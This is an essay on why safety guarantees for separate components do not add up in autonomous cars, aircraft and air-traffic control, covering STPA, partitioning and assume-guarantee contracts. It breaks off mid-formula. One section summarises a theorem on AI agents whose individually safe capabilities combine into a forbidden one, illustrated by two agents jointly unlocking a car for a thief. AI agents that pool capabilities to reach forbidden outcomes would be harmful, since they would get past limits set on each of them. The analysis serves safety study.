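# Why component safety guarantees do not carry over to autonomous cars, aircraft and air-traffic control

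## What a safety guarantee covers, and how it can fail in combination

Car makers and aircraft makers build their products from parts that different teams, often at different companies, design and check separately. An automated car has cameras, software that detects pedestrians in the camera images, a planner that chooses a path, and brakes. An airliner has engines, altimeters, an autopilot and a device that warns of nearby traffic, and it flies through airspace where controllers on the ground keep it apart from other aircraft. Someone can usually produce evidence that each part behaves well, such as a test record or a mathematical proof. Safety engineers have long treated whether the parts are safe together as a separate question, because some accidents happen even though every part did what its designers specified.

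A *component* here means a part that engineers can specify, build and test separately, such as an altimeter or the object detector behind a car's camera. A *system* is a collection of components organised to perform some function. A system made up of other systems is usually called a "system of systems". Čaušević lists several rival definitions of this term in *A Risk and Threat Assessment Approaches Overview in Autonomous Systems of Systems*, and doubts that one will ever suit everybody. The most useful comes from Maier (1998), who notes early in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* that a personal computer would qualify if the term were read literally, since its disk drive and monitor are systems too.

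Maier proposed two tests for a system of systems. The parts must be operationally independent, meaning that each could still do useful work for its operator if the whole were taken apart. They must also be managerially independent, meaning that separate owners actually buy and run them for their own purposes. A missile fails because its motor and sensor do not operate independently. An air-defence network of radars, missile batteries and command centres passes if no single authority buys and commands all of them. Size, complexity and distance are not criteria. The US National Airspace System, one of the standard examples in IEEE's *Systems Of Systems*, contains airliners, helicopters and control towers that answer to different organisations. By the same tests, one driverless taxi is a system, and a fleet of them sharing streets with a city's fire engines is part of a system of systems. The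 difference matters for safety because the designers of a system of systems mostly control the interfaces and, as Maier observes, do not fully control how the parts develop or operate.

A *guarantee* is a property that somebody has shown to hold for a component or a system. Every guarantee depends on *assumptions*, which are conditions that the surroundings must meet for it to apply. For example, the software for a jet's thrust reverser may work safely only as long as the engine controller keeps the engine under control. When engineers write down a guarantee together with its assumptions, they call the pair a contract. But many assumptions are never written down, usually because they seemed too obvious to mention.

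Components in a car or an aircraft also run in a *closed loop*, meaning that a component's outputs change the world and so affect its next inputs. When an object detector is tested on recorded video, the next frame is the same whatever the detector reports. On the road, if it misses a pedestrian, the car does not brake, and the next frame shows her closer than she would be in video recorded from a carefully driven car.

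### Reliable and safe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for much of her career that reliable parts are not enough to make a system safe. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that turns out its product year after year while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is therefore reliable but unsafe. Safety can also depend on behaviour that counts as unreliable under this definition, as when operators prevent an accident by departing from the written procedure.

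The words "under given conditions" limit what a reliability figure covers. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes worked as designed, but stopping in time required more than they were designed to do. Reliability still matters, because an airliner whose engines stop over the ocean is in danger. But a reliability figure describes behaviour against a specification, and the specification may have left out the hazard that hurts people.

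Safety engineers therefore look for *hazards*. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Two aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow are in a hazardous state, even though most such pairs do not collide. Individual parts also have hazards, but these are rarely the interesting ones. Leveson's column in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a valve whose sharp edges could cut a mechanic's hand. The edges do not affect whether the valve will help to release radiation from a power station, and finding that out requires examining the station.

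### Why engineers want guarantees to add up

One response would be to examine only whole systems, and aviation regulators come close to this. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but has only weak arrangements for anything smaller, according to *Compositional Certification* by John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International. Rushby, who has worked on this problem for decades, is sympathetic to the regulators' caution but also describes its drawbacks.

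Certification is a significant part of the price of an aircraft, so a supplier could save a lot of money if it could make the safety argument for a piece of software once and reuse it on every aircraft that carries the software. An aircraft maker choosing among several suppliers would also gain, since it would need to argue only that each candidate fits. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) requires that the argument about fit cost less than examining everything together and be no less safe, a condition that enthusiasts tend to leave out.

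Assumptions also get lost when components are reused. Leveson's column in *Communications of the ACM* recounts how inertial reference software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to the loss of the launcher when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. *Efficient Software Component Reuse in Safety-Critical Systems* (Land, Åkerholm and Carlson, 2011) describes a more everyday form of the problem. A reusable component goes into several systems, each with its own definition of a hazard, while safety standards are written on the assumption that development starts from one system and works downwards.

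These systems also have too many possible states to test them all. In the same column, Leveson cites an estimate of 10⁴⁰ states for TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. Checking a billion states every second would take about 3 × 10²³ years, and TCAS is only one component of one aircraft. A system of systems is even harder to test, because nobody owns all of it and its components change whenever an airline or a city buys something new.

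Engineers routinely and successfully reason from the properties of parts to those of the whole. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, distinguishes properties that people want most of the time from properties they want all the time. Drivers tolerate a car that occasionally fails to start, but not one that occasionally fails to stop. The reasoning tends to break down for properties of the second kind, generally because of an unexpected interaction. How badly it breaks down depends on how much the parts interact. Rushby's *Composition of Critical Properties* gives the 1960s car as the easy case, since its components interacted little.

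Designers can also choose to keep interaction low. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) credits the safety of air-traffic control to that choice. Controllers work in separate sectors, hand aircraft over by tightly limited procedures, and keep aircraft far enough apart that somebody has time to notice and correct a mistake. This wide spacing reduces the number of aircraft that the same airspace can hold.

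### Two ways for correct parts to fail together

The hardest case is when a system fails in operation even though its engineers verified each component, listed the properties the design needs, and verified those too. In his lecture slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby identifies two ways this can happen.

One kind of failure is a missing requirement. The whole system needed some property S, but nobody thought to list it. Trying to verify S would have exposed the failure. A common reason for the omission is that S can't be expressed in the terms used to describe the parts, just as "collision" isn't part of the description of a brake or a steering rack. Phantom traffic jams are a mild example. Waves of braking move backwards along a motorway with no obstruction anywhere, even though every car may be keeping its distance and stopping in good time. A jam is an *emergent property*, one that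 no single car has and that arises from how the cars respond to each other, so a specification for a car's brakes has no obvious place to forbid it.

The other is a missing interaction. Rushby writes it like this:

A || B ⊢ P  and  A || C ⊢ Q,  but  A || B || C ⊬ P

The double bar means "running together with", and the symbol ⊢ means that one can prove the property on its right. The engineers have proved that A and B together deliver P, and that A and C together deliver Q. When they run all three, the proof of P no longer holds, even though A and B are unchanged, because it assumed that C was absent or did not interfere. If C can interfere with the interaction between A and B (Rushby's example is C breaking down), P can fail while A and B behave correctly, and C may be behaving correctly too as far as Q is concerned.

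C can interfere through the physical surroundings as well as through a wire or a data link. Concorde's designers normally considered how the tyres affected the rest of the aircraft through the wheels and through the heat they gave off after take-off. But pieces of a disintegrating tyre could also fly into the fuel tanks in the wing. Rushby uses the case to show why a tyre cannot be certified as safe for every aircraft, because the same burst tyre might pose no such hazard in a design with the tanks elsewhere. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues call an influence through the surroundings a "hidden channel" when the component causing it does not detect it and the designers have left it out of their models. Cars on a busy road constantly influence one another through the surroundings, and drivers learn far more from how other cars move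 than from indicators and horns.

The two failures need different work. Checking more interactions will not reveal a requirement that nobody has stated; somebody has to ask what people would object to about the whole system. When an interaction has been missed, the stated requirement is right, but the argument that the system meets it is incomplete. Rushby attributes both failures to plain ignorance, and suspects that talk of "emergence" in this field is "more glitter than substance".

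### Two aircraft that each avoid the other

A small example from air-traffic research shows a missing interaction in full. Narkawicz and Muñoz (2011), in *State-Based Implicit Coordination and Applications*, a NASA study, consider two aircraft that broadcast their positions and velocities. Software on board each one computes a new course if trouble lies ahead. Let **s** be the position of one aircraft relative to the other, **v** its relative velocity, and D the required separation, typically 5 nautical miles. If both hold their courses, their relative position after a time t is **s** + t**v**. They are in conflict if

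|**s** + t**v**| < D  for some t ≥ 0.

Narkawicz and Muñoz call an avoidance algorithm *independent* if every manoeuvre it returns removes the conflict, provided the other aircraft holds its course. Two algorithms are *coordinated* if the conflict disappears when both aircraft manoeuvre at once. Even if both aircraft use independent algorithms, those algorithms may not be coordinated.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height are 20 nautical miles apart and flying straight at each other, each at 450 knots. Each has a system that offers its pilots a 29-degree turn, left or right as they prefer. Either turn is enough if the other aircraft flies straight. The relative path swings by half the angle of the turn, so the aircraft miss by 20 × sin 14.5°, or just over 5 nautical miles. The same guarantee holds for the other aircraft.

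Now both crews act on it. If both turn right, they pass about 9.7 miles apart (20 × sin 29°), which is better than either system's guarantee. If one turns left and the other right, both turn towards the same side, say north. Their northward speeds are equal, so they gain no sideways separation and keep getting closer. They collide after about 91 seconds, compared with 80 if neither crew had acted.

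Both proofs are correct, but each applies only when the other aircraft flies straight, and here neither does. In Rushby's notation, A is the pair of aircraft on their straight courses, B is the avoidance system on one, C is the avoidance system on the other, and P and Q are both "stay 5 miles apart". Without a proof that covers this encounter, nobody has ruled out a collision, although the aircraft can still avoid one, and two right turns work very well.

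A good result in one joint trial does not rule out failure in combination. Narkawicz and Muñoz examined a published algorithm, Modified Voltage Potential, in a sample encounter. When one aircraft turned, the separation was 4.77 miles, which is too little. When both turned, it was 6.83 miles, which looks safe. They then found another encounter in which both aircraft followed the algorithm and still came too close, at 4.85 miles, and they checked that result by machine.

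*A Criteria Standard for Conflict Resolution* (Muñoz, Butler and colleagues, 2010) repairs the two-aircraft case with a mathematical condition that includes the choice of side. One aircraft acting alone may turn either way, but when both act, they must choose matching directions. Any two algorithms that satisfy the condition are safe together, even if rival manufacturers wrote them. The repaired guarantee assumes, among other things, that positions are accurate, turns are instantaneous and only two aircraft are in conflict. Narkawicz and Muñoz, whose framework supplies the proofs, accept that conflicts among three or more aircraft will sometimes occur and leave them to later work.

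Engineers draw different lessons from cases like this one. Leveson and her colleagues would start from the hazards of the whole system, including its people and organisations, and work down to what each part must and must not do. Researchers in formal verification would still build the system's guarantee from its parts, but they would write down every assumption and check it against what the other parts deliver. Others would judge the combined system by how often it has harmed people per mile driven or hour flown.

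## The case for analysing the system as a whole

Engineers usually study a complicated machine by taking it apart, examining the pieces and adding up the results. Leveson argues for starting from the whole system instead, on the grounds that this method works only under certain conditions and safety seldom meets them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions: each part must operate independently and behave the same on a test bench as in the finished product, no feedback loops can link the parts, and engineers must be able to examine the interactions two at a time. The weight of an airliner easily meets these conditions, since it is the sum of the weights of the pieces, and the reliability of simple electrical and mechanical equipment comes close enough. Leveson and Thomas argue that the conditions do not hold for the safety of a machine that depends on software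 and people.

Older methods of hazard analysis assume that these conditions hold. Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, lists how each component could fail and what would follow. Fault-tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. Both are used mainly to find component failures, but Leveson and Thomas give examples of losses in which no component failed. Rental cars once brought the Washington State ferries to a standstill because a rental company had fitted a device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as a parked car does on a moving ferry. An engineer listing the ways the device could fail would not have found the problem, because the device was working.

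### Safety as a problem of control

If safety depends on how the parts interact, someone or something has to control the interactions as well as the parts. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), describes an accident as the result of inadequate control over a safety constraint, such as "aircraft stay a minimum distance apart". A controller can be a pilot, an autopilot, a manager or a regulator. It issues commands, receives feedback, and relies on a *process model*, its current picture of what it controls. In her Communications of the ACM column, Leveson names a wrong process model as the most common cause of accidents that stem from unsafe commands. A pilot who thinks the aircraft is flying normally when it has stalled will not start the recovery. Software can likewise issue a command that would be right for a state the aircraft is not in.

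Leveson and Thomas describe an example from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz. The rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted well in the real aircraft. The cause was in the simulator's software, which left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, the pilots braked longer and harder. Someone who looked only at the pedals would have bought stronger ones or blamed the pilots.

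Organisations also exercise control over the system. If every airline chose its own best arrival time, too many aircraft would try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm, so air-traffic control restricts them all. Company rules, insurance, regulation and courts also restrict what people do. Leveson's *Safety-III*, a paper mostly about hospitals, describes a nurse who did not give a patient a drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had resulted. This operation was new and required the drug, but nobody had told her, the doctor was also confused about whose job it was, and the electronic record did not say. The hospital traced these causes only after the third such incident. Leveson credits many of aviation's most effective safety improvements to social and organisational changes, not to changes in the aircraft alone. She adds that systems theory should supplement the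 study of separate parts rather than replace it, a milder position than some of her followers take.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system with both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling* will have accidents sooner or later, however careful its staff are. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not expect and the operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to step in. Leveson is more hopeful, and points to aviation, an extremely complex system with very low accident rates. In Perrow's terms, the wide spacing between aircraft loosens the coupling.

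Rushby says his diagnosis is very similar to Perrow's. He suggests giving components more autonomy as one way to reduce both features. Each component would then pursue a goal and adapt to what happens around it. But he also notes that intelligent components can frustrate the goals of the whole system, as he thinks the pilots did on Air France flight 447. A driverless car in city traffic is an autonomous component of this kind.

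DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recently argued for this view. Its *Reductionism vs Systems approach* compares finding the possible routes to an accident in a complex system to finding needles in a haystack. Analysts who rely on FMEA use checklists based on past findings, which become less useful as the system grows or when a new technology such as AI changes it. They also miss routes that do not involve a component failure, and cannot tell how many routes remain undiscovered. DNV recommends that analysts build several models of the same system, covering its composition, environment, structure and mechanisms. The essay gives no trial results. DNV acknowledges that the models do not guarantee that analysts will find every route, so it also recommends designing systems that can absorb unforeseen triggering events.

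### STPA, worked on a car's command to stop

Leveson's own search method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which she and Thomas divide into four steps. The driverless taxi used here to illustrate them is invented.

The analysts begin with *losses*, meaning whatever the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. For the taxi these might be death or injury, and damage to property. Then they list the hazards. Each one has to describe the whole system, so "brake failure" does not qualify; it names a component, and it is only one possible cause of trouble. Two hazards will do for this example:

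- **H1:** the taxi is too close to a person, vehicle or object for its speed.
- **H2:** the taxi is standing where other traffic could hit it, or where it blocks an emergency vehicle.

Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the taxi must keep a safe distance for its speed". Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards, because omissions are harder to notice in a long list.

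The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The taxi's brakes and wheels are at the bottom. Above them is the driving software, which can command a stop. Next come the remote-assistance staff, who respond to the taxi's requests for help, then the managers who set the rules for staff and software, and then a regulator. Drawing the diagram can already reveal a flaw, such as remote staff being able to tell the taxi to move off without seeing what is behind it.

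The analysts then ask how each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. STPA lists four ways this can happen, and analysts call each result an *unsafe control action*.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example for the command to stop | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The software does not command a stop when a pedestrian is crossing the taxi's path | H1 |
| Given when harmful | The software commands a stop while the taxi is on a railway crossing | H2 |
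| Too early, too late or out of order | The software commands a stop more than X seconds after a pedestrian steps into the path | H1 |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The software releases the brakes before the pedestrian is clear, or keeps the taxi standing outside a fire station after she has gone | H1, H2 |

Each entry in the list of unsafe actions has to state the context, since stopping is harmless in most places but dangerous on a railway crossing. The context must be the real situation rather than the software's estimate of it, because a wrong estimate is a cause of unsafe actions, and analysts look for causes in a later step. They list an unsafe action even if a backup would probably prevent the harm. Braking too gently counts as a command that is harmful when given, because the amount of braking is wrong.

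Engineers must work out the X in the table. Suppose the taxi is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and can slow by 7 metres per second every second on a dry road. It needs 13.9² / (2 × 7), or about 14 metres, to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, X can be at most about 0.45 seconds. If the command comes one second after she steps out, the taxi hits her at about 37 km/h. On a wet road, where the taxi might slow by only 5 metres per second every second, X can be at most about 0.05 seconds.

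In the last step, the analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. Suppose the pedestrian detector waits half a second before reporting anyone, so that shadows do not trigger a stop. The planner's developers assumed that reports arrive immediately. Both components meet their specifications, but the command to stop still comes too late. The scenario may also include higher levels of the diagram. Perhaps passengers complained about needless stops, a manager asked for fewer of them, and an engineer lengthened the wait from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

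Other scenarios cover correct commands that have no effect, perhaps because the road is icy or a second controller overrides them. The analysts turn every scenario into a requirement. In the pedestrian scenario, the requirement would limit the total time between the pedestrian's first step and the braking command. Neither the detector team nor the planner team would have found this limit in its own specification, and they would have to divide the time between them.

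### Does it find more than the older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, took much less time and cost much less money. The claim about causes has spread widely. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) says that STPA's findings are often considered a superset of what reliability-based methods identify.

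*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, divided into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or the TCAS collision-avoidance system). The groups had two hours of training in each method and then up to two hours to write down safety requirements for the software. The students did not know the hypotheses.

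| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements found | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Share of requirement types found | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA came first on both measures of what the students found. It was also the slowest, which contradicts the claim about cost, at least for beginners. Per minute of work, it produced only about a tenth more requirements than FMEA. The shares in the top row add up to 1, so they are best read as portions of everything the students wrote down. They do not show how many requirements all three methods missed, or whether the STPA groups found everything that the FMEA groups found, so this experiment does not test the superset claim. Most of the students were also new to safety analysis, and there were only nine sessions.

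*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a later study with experienced participants for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA specialists worked with others from the European and Brazilian regulators, NASA and the UN's aviation agency, ICAO. They learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that had already been through the standard process. The organisers then revealed problems that had come up in operation and that neither the participants nor the original teams had known about. The participants had found real flaws that the original teams had overlooked. Most also thought that STPA would catch the automation and human-factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice.

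This is a better test than one in a classroom, because the flaws were real and the participants did not know them in advance. But the main findings come from surveys of the participants and do not include a count of the flaws each method found and missed. The judgement about the 737 MAX came after the accidents, when everyone knew what to look for. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook for STPA, the method being evaluated. The report does not claim to settle the matter for regulators, and notes that the specialists did not take STPA through a full certification project.

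*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) summarises a pilot study in which Google used STPA to examine the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small effort, but no comparable team tried an older method such as fault tree analysis. Official bodies have begun to adopt STPA, and ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) offers guidance on using it. STPA probably finds some hazards that the older methods miss, but the evidence is much weaker on how many, and on whether a team that uses STPA can safely drop the older methods.

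### A theorem about safe parts that are unsafe together

The comparisons concern a method of searching. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, offers a mathematical argument that a search of the separate parts can't be enough. The subject is AI systems assembled from separate tools and software agents. Spera represents each agent by a set of capabilities and adds rules of the form "anyone who has everything in S also gains T". The *closure* of a set A, written cl(A), contains A and everything that the rules allow someone to gain from it. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, then A is safe when

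cl(A) ∩ F = ∅.

Spera's theorem states that there are safe sets A and B whose union is unsafe. The proof needs three capabilities and one rule, {u₁, u₂} → {f}, where f is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot apply the rule, but two agents with one each can together gain f. For example, one agent might be able to look up where a car is parked and another to unlock its doors, and only the pair can lead a thief to an open car. The two aircraft that turned towards the same side are a looser example.

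The theorem also implies that checking the parts is enough when every rule has only one input, because two agents can then gain nothing together that neither could gain alone. The danger comes from outcomes that need two or more inputs from different agents, so those are the ones to look for.

Spera concedes that the underlying fact is old. Logicians knew that rules with joint conditions behave like this, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless-looking privileges. Spera claims that applying it to AI agents is new, as are the results on how hard the checking is. Spera works at Minerva CQ, a company in California, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so Spera has a commercial interest in persuading readers that they need such checks.

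Spera also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks contained at least one step that needed several inputs together. Joint conditions are therefore common in such software, but the figure does not measure how often they lead to harm, and Spera does not claim that any of the tasks involved a safety incident. An automated rule identified most of the joint conditions in one of the benchmarks, and tests on two further datasets were still pending.

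The theorem proves that safe parts can be unsafe together, not that they usually are or that no argument from the parts could ever succeed. Spera's claim that better component design cannot repair the problem holds only for checks that ignore what the other components contribute. An engineer who certifies the first agent on condition that nobody nearby holds u₂ has a sound guarantee, provided somebody enforces the condition. Once the rules are known, a computer can also check the combined set quickly. Writing down every rule is harder, and nobody knows how to do it for a car among pedestrians and lorries. The framework also leaves out time, so it cannot represent a braking command that comes half a second late.

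### Incomplete lists, skilled analysts and missing probabilities

An STPA analysis can also be incomplete, because analysts can leave commands out of the diagram, fail to think of some contexts, or omit hazards from the first list. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe action "provably complete", and it is hard to think of a fifth, but this covers only the ways in which a *given* command can be unsafe. An analyst who never thinks of fire engines will not write H2 as it stands above, and will have no reason to look for a taxi that waits too long outside a fire station.

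Leveson's own criticism of simulation also applies to STPA. In her column she objects that a simulator can only show that engineers have dealt with the things they thought of, because nobody can know what the unknown unknowns are. But the handbook advertises STPA as a way to identify unknown unknowns early in development. STPA may well turn up things that surprise the analysts, but they can't tell when they have found them all.

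Proponents of whole-system analysis reasonably argue that a short list of general hazards is easier to get right than a list of every way thousands of parts could break. People mostly agree on the losses they want to avoid. The later steps of the analysis also help correct the earlier ones, because an unsafe action that matches no hazard is a sign that a hazard is missing from the list. This makes omissions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

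Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure, the diagram STPA uses, does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread between them. Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks were related in this way. An analyst could still think of a burst tyre when writing the loss scenarios, but the diagram's arrows, which represent commands and feedback, would not help. An engineer who walks around the aircraft asking what could hit what may be better at finding such hazards.

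Results also depend on who does the work. Thomas and Van Houdt warn that success is limited without an expert facilitator, who typically needs years of experience on large projects, and that personalities and biases matter when choosing the team. Any demanding method probably depends on skill in this way, but it makes the claims for STPA harder to test, since a defender can blame a poor result on the facilitator. DNV would reply that FMEA depends even more on the analyst's experience, because it offers no model of the system to guide the search. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) responds with a stricter procedure for writing loss scenarios, meant to help newcomers who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. A fair trial would have several teams analyse the same system separately, then compare their findings.

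Finally, STPA is a worst-case method that does not estimate how likely anything is, and a large analysis can produce more requirements than engineers can handle. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) puts the number for a helicopter operation or an autonomous-vehicle system at up to a few thousand, with few established ways to rank them. Engineers can rank requirements by the severity of the loss each one traces back to, but a taxi company using that ranking still could not decide whether to work first on a fatal scenario that might occur once a year or on one that might occur once a century.

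Leveson regards most such probabilities as fiction. Pumps and relays wear out in statistically regular ways, but software does the same thing every time under the same conditions, and people make decisions. The handbook mentions an aircraft battery manufacturer that expected a certain malfunction once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Leveson has examined hundreds of accident reports and writes that in virtually every case a probabilistic assessment had ruled the accident out.

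However, accident reports are a poor sample for judging this, because systems with sound risk estimates seldom have accidents, and so the reports mostly contain the estimates that failed. The same caution applies to her observation that none of these accidents came from software that wrongly implemented good requirements, since testing and proof may have removed many such errors before anyone was hurt. In *Safety-III* she more mildly calls the accuracy of the numbers "controversial". Other researchers have tried to add numbers to STPA. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) cites work that combines it with risk scores and with Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities). These additions bring back the problem of where the numbers come from.

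### What "emergent" explains

Leveson calls safety an emergent property, and much of her case seems to depend on that word, which Rushby distrusts. Some philosophers call emergence *strong* when it is not obvious that anyone could calculate the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts. Emergence is *weak* when one can calculate that behaviour only by simulating the whole system. Rushby thinks weak emergence looks like another name for behaviour that current theories do not explain. Once somebody explains it, the property becomes merely "resultant", a plain consequence of the parts.

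A description of single cars can predict ordinary traffic jams if it includes the rule that in heavy traffic a faster car cannot overtake and has to brake. More sophisticated models even predict phantom jams. On this view, an engineer who calls a failure emergent is only admitting that the description of the parts left something out.

Leveson can accept nearly all of this. Her argument does not need emergent properties to be mysterious, and STPA would be pointless if nobody could explain them in advance. Rushby accepts that the missing detail may be substantial, and that a theory of the whole is sometimes the better tool even when a theory of the parts exists. Physicists, for example, can derive the behaviour of a gas from its molecules, but they still use Boyle's law. He also allows that taking systems apart may no longer be an adequate way to design them, because engineers now build them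 from components they do not fully understand.

Leveson and Rushby differ over what to do about this ignorance. Leveson argues that safety requires considering the whole system from the start and deriving the requirements for the parts from that. Rushby would like to restrict how parts can affect one another until local guarantees can be combined "reasonably safely". He calls this a "crazy idea", but notes that formal methods already achieve it on a small scale.

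## The case for building a system guarantee from its parts

In Rushby's approach, engineers would first remove the ways components can affect one another by accident, then prove that the intended interactions are correct. The order matters because a proof about two components is worth little if a third can interfere with them unnoticed.

According to Rushby, components surprise their designers in two ways. They may affect each other along a pathway nobody expected, as when one program overwrites another's memory, or they may behave unexpectedly along a known pathway, as when an autopilot sends a wrong number down its intended data link. Rushby thinks engineering can reduce both problems, but he presents the work as a research agenda. In 2011 he judged it generally infeasible to guarantee a system's critical properties from those of its components.

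### Partitioning

On older airliners, each major function had its own computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system, but it could not stop that system from calculating. Modern aircraft run many critical functions on the same computers and networks, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics (the industry's certification guidance, DO-297, dates from 2005). This sharing allows a fault in one function to affect others in ways that were not possible when they ran on separate computers.

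*Partitioning* closes them again, so that each program runs as if it had a computer and a network to itself. On a shared network, a faulty component might transmit constantly and block the others' messages. Engineers therefore put extra hardware between each component and the network to limit how often, or when, the component can transmit. Natural radiation can cause faults in this hardware too, which makes it hard to design. On a shared processor, a small supervising program called a separation kernel stops one program from writing into another's memory or taking all the processing time. A configuration lists which programs may communicate, and for an aircraft it runs to many megabytes.

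Partitioning addresses the case in which A and B together satisfy property P, but adding C breaks it. If C can affect A and B only through the listed pathways, and none of those pathways affects P, the old proof of P still holds. Rushby calls this "preservation of prior properties".

Partitioning alone, however, ensures only that information does not flow where it should not. Rushby gives the example of a computer that holds both secret and unclassified data, with a program between them that removes the secrets. Partitioning ensures that no data bypasses this program, but somebody still has to show that the program removes the secrets. Safety nearly always depends on what the components compute, so it also needs proof that they compute it correctly.

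Partitioning also covers only networks, processors and the resources that engineers build on them. Rushby concedes that a system remains vulnerable to "pathways through the plant" (the physical machinery), such as the one from Concorde's tyres to its fuel tanks. Cars on a public road have very little partitioning between them beyond kerbs and painted lines.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

For the interactions that remain, engineers use *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Namjoshi and Trefler (2000) give a typical rule for two components, M₁ and M₂:

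from {f} M₁ {h} and {h} M₂ {g}, conclude {f} M₁ || M₂ {g}.

The expression {f} M₁ {h} means that M₁ guarantees h whenever f holds. If M₂ guarantees g whenever h holds, then the two running together guarantee g whenever f holds, and nobody has to examine the combination directly. The hard part is often finding a property h that M₁ can guarantee and that is enough for M₂ to guarantee g.

This rule applies when dependence runs only one way, but components in a closed loop depend on each other, and circular reasoning about them can lead to false conclusions. Suppose two driverless cars meet at a narrow bridge, and each manufacturer guarantees that its car will eventually cross if the other one does. These guarantees don't ensure that either car crosses. Both cars could wait forever without breaking them, because each guarantee applies only if the other car crosses.

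Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications*, point out another weakness of guarantees in this "if" form. A component can break its guarantee now and be excused because its surroundings break the assumption later. They instead require the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. Suppose two cars each guarantee to stay in lane for at least one step longer than the other does. Both start in lane, and if both have stayed there up to some step, both stay there at the next, so neither ever leaves.

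This argument works because a car that leaves its lane does so at a definite moment. It does not work for the bridge example, because there is no moment at which a car has failed to cross "eventually". *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) uses the same ordering in time to make circular reasoning sound for computer networks, and includes time as an explicit variable in the properties.

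Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give rules for calculating with contracts. A contract C = (A, G) is a pair of sets of behaviours, where a behaviour can be thought of as a complete history of what happens. A contains the histories in which the assumption holds. G contains those in which the component keeps its contract, including every history that violates the assumption, since the component then owes nothing. Two contracts combine like this:

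C₁ || C₂ = ( (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂),  G₁ ∩ G₂ )

The symbols ∩, ∪ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". The combined guarantee is that both components keep their contracts. The combined assumption is that either both original assumptions hold or a component breaks its contract, which correct components never do. If one component's guarantee ensures part of what the other assumes, the surroundings do not have to ensure that part.

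For the cars at the bridge, the formula gives a guarantee that both cross or neither does, along with an assumption that rules out the case where neither does. Avoiding the stand-off becomes a condition that something else, such as a traffic light, has to meet, so the formula avoids wrongly implying that both cars cross.

### A car that sees far enough and still hits the obstacle

An invented car shows what a missing contract can cost. It travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and its detector reports any stationary obstacle that is 60 metres ahead. After a command to stop, the brakes take 0.5 seconds to act and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The car therefore needs

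15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres.

An engineer who compares the two specifications finds 33.75 metres to spare. But a tracker between the detector and the brakes follows each object through several camera frames before passing it on, so that a flicker in one image does not stop the car. This takes 3 seconds, and nobody has written that down. The car travels another 45 metres in that time, so it needs 71.25 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 42 km/h, although the detector and the brakes both met their specifications.

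Incer and colleagues describe an operation, the *quotient*, that works out the contract for a missing component. If C = (A, G) is the contract for the whole system and C′ = (A′, G′) is the contract for the parts that already exist, the missing part must satisfy

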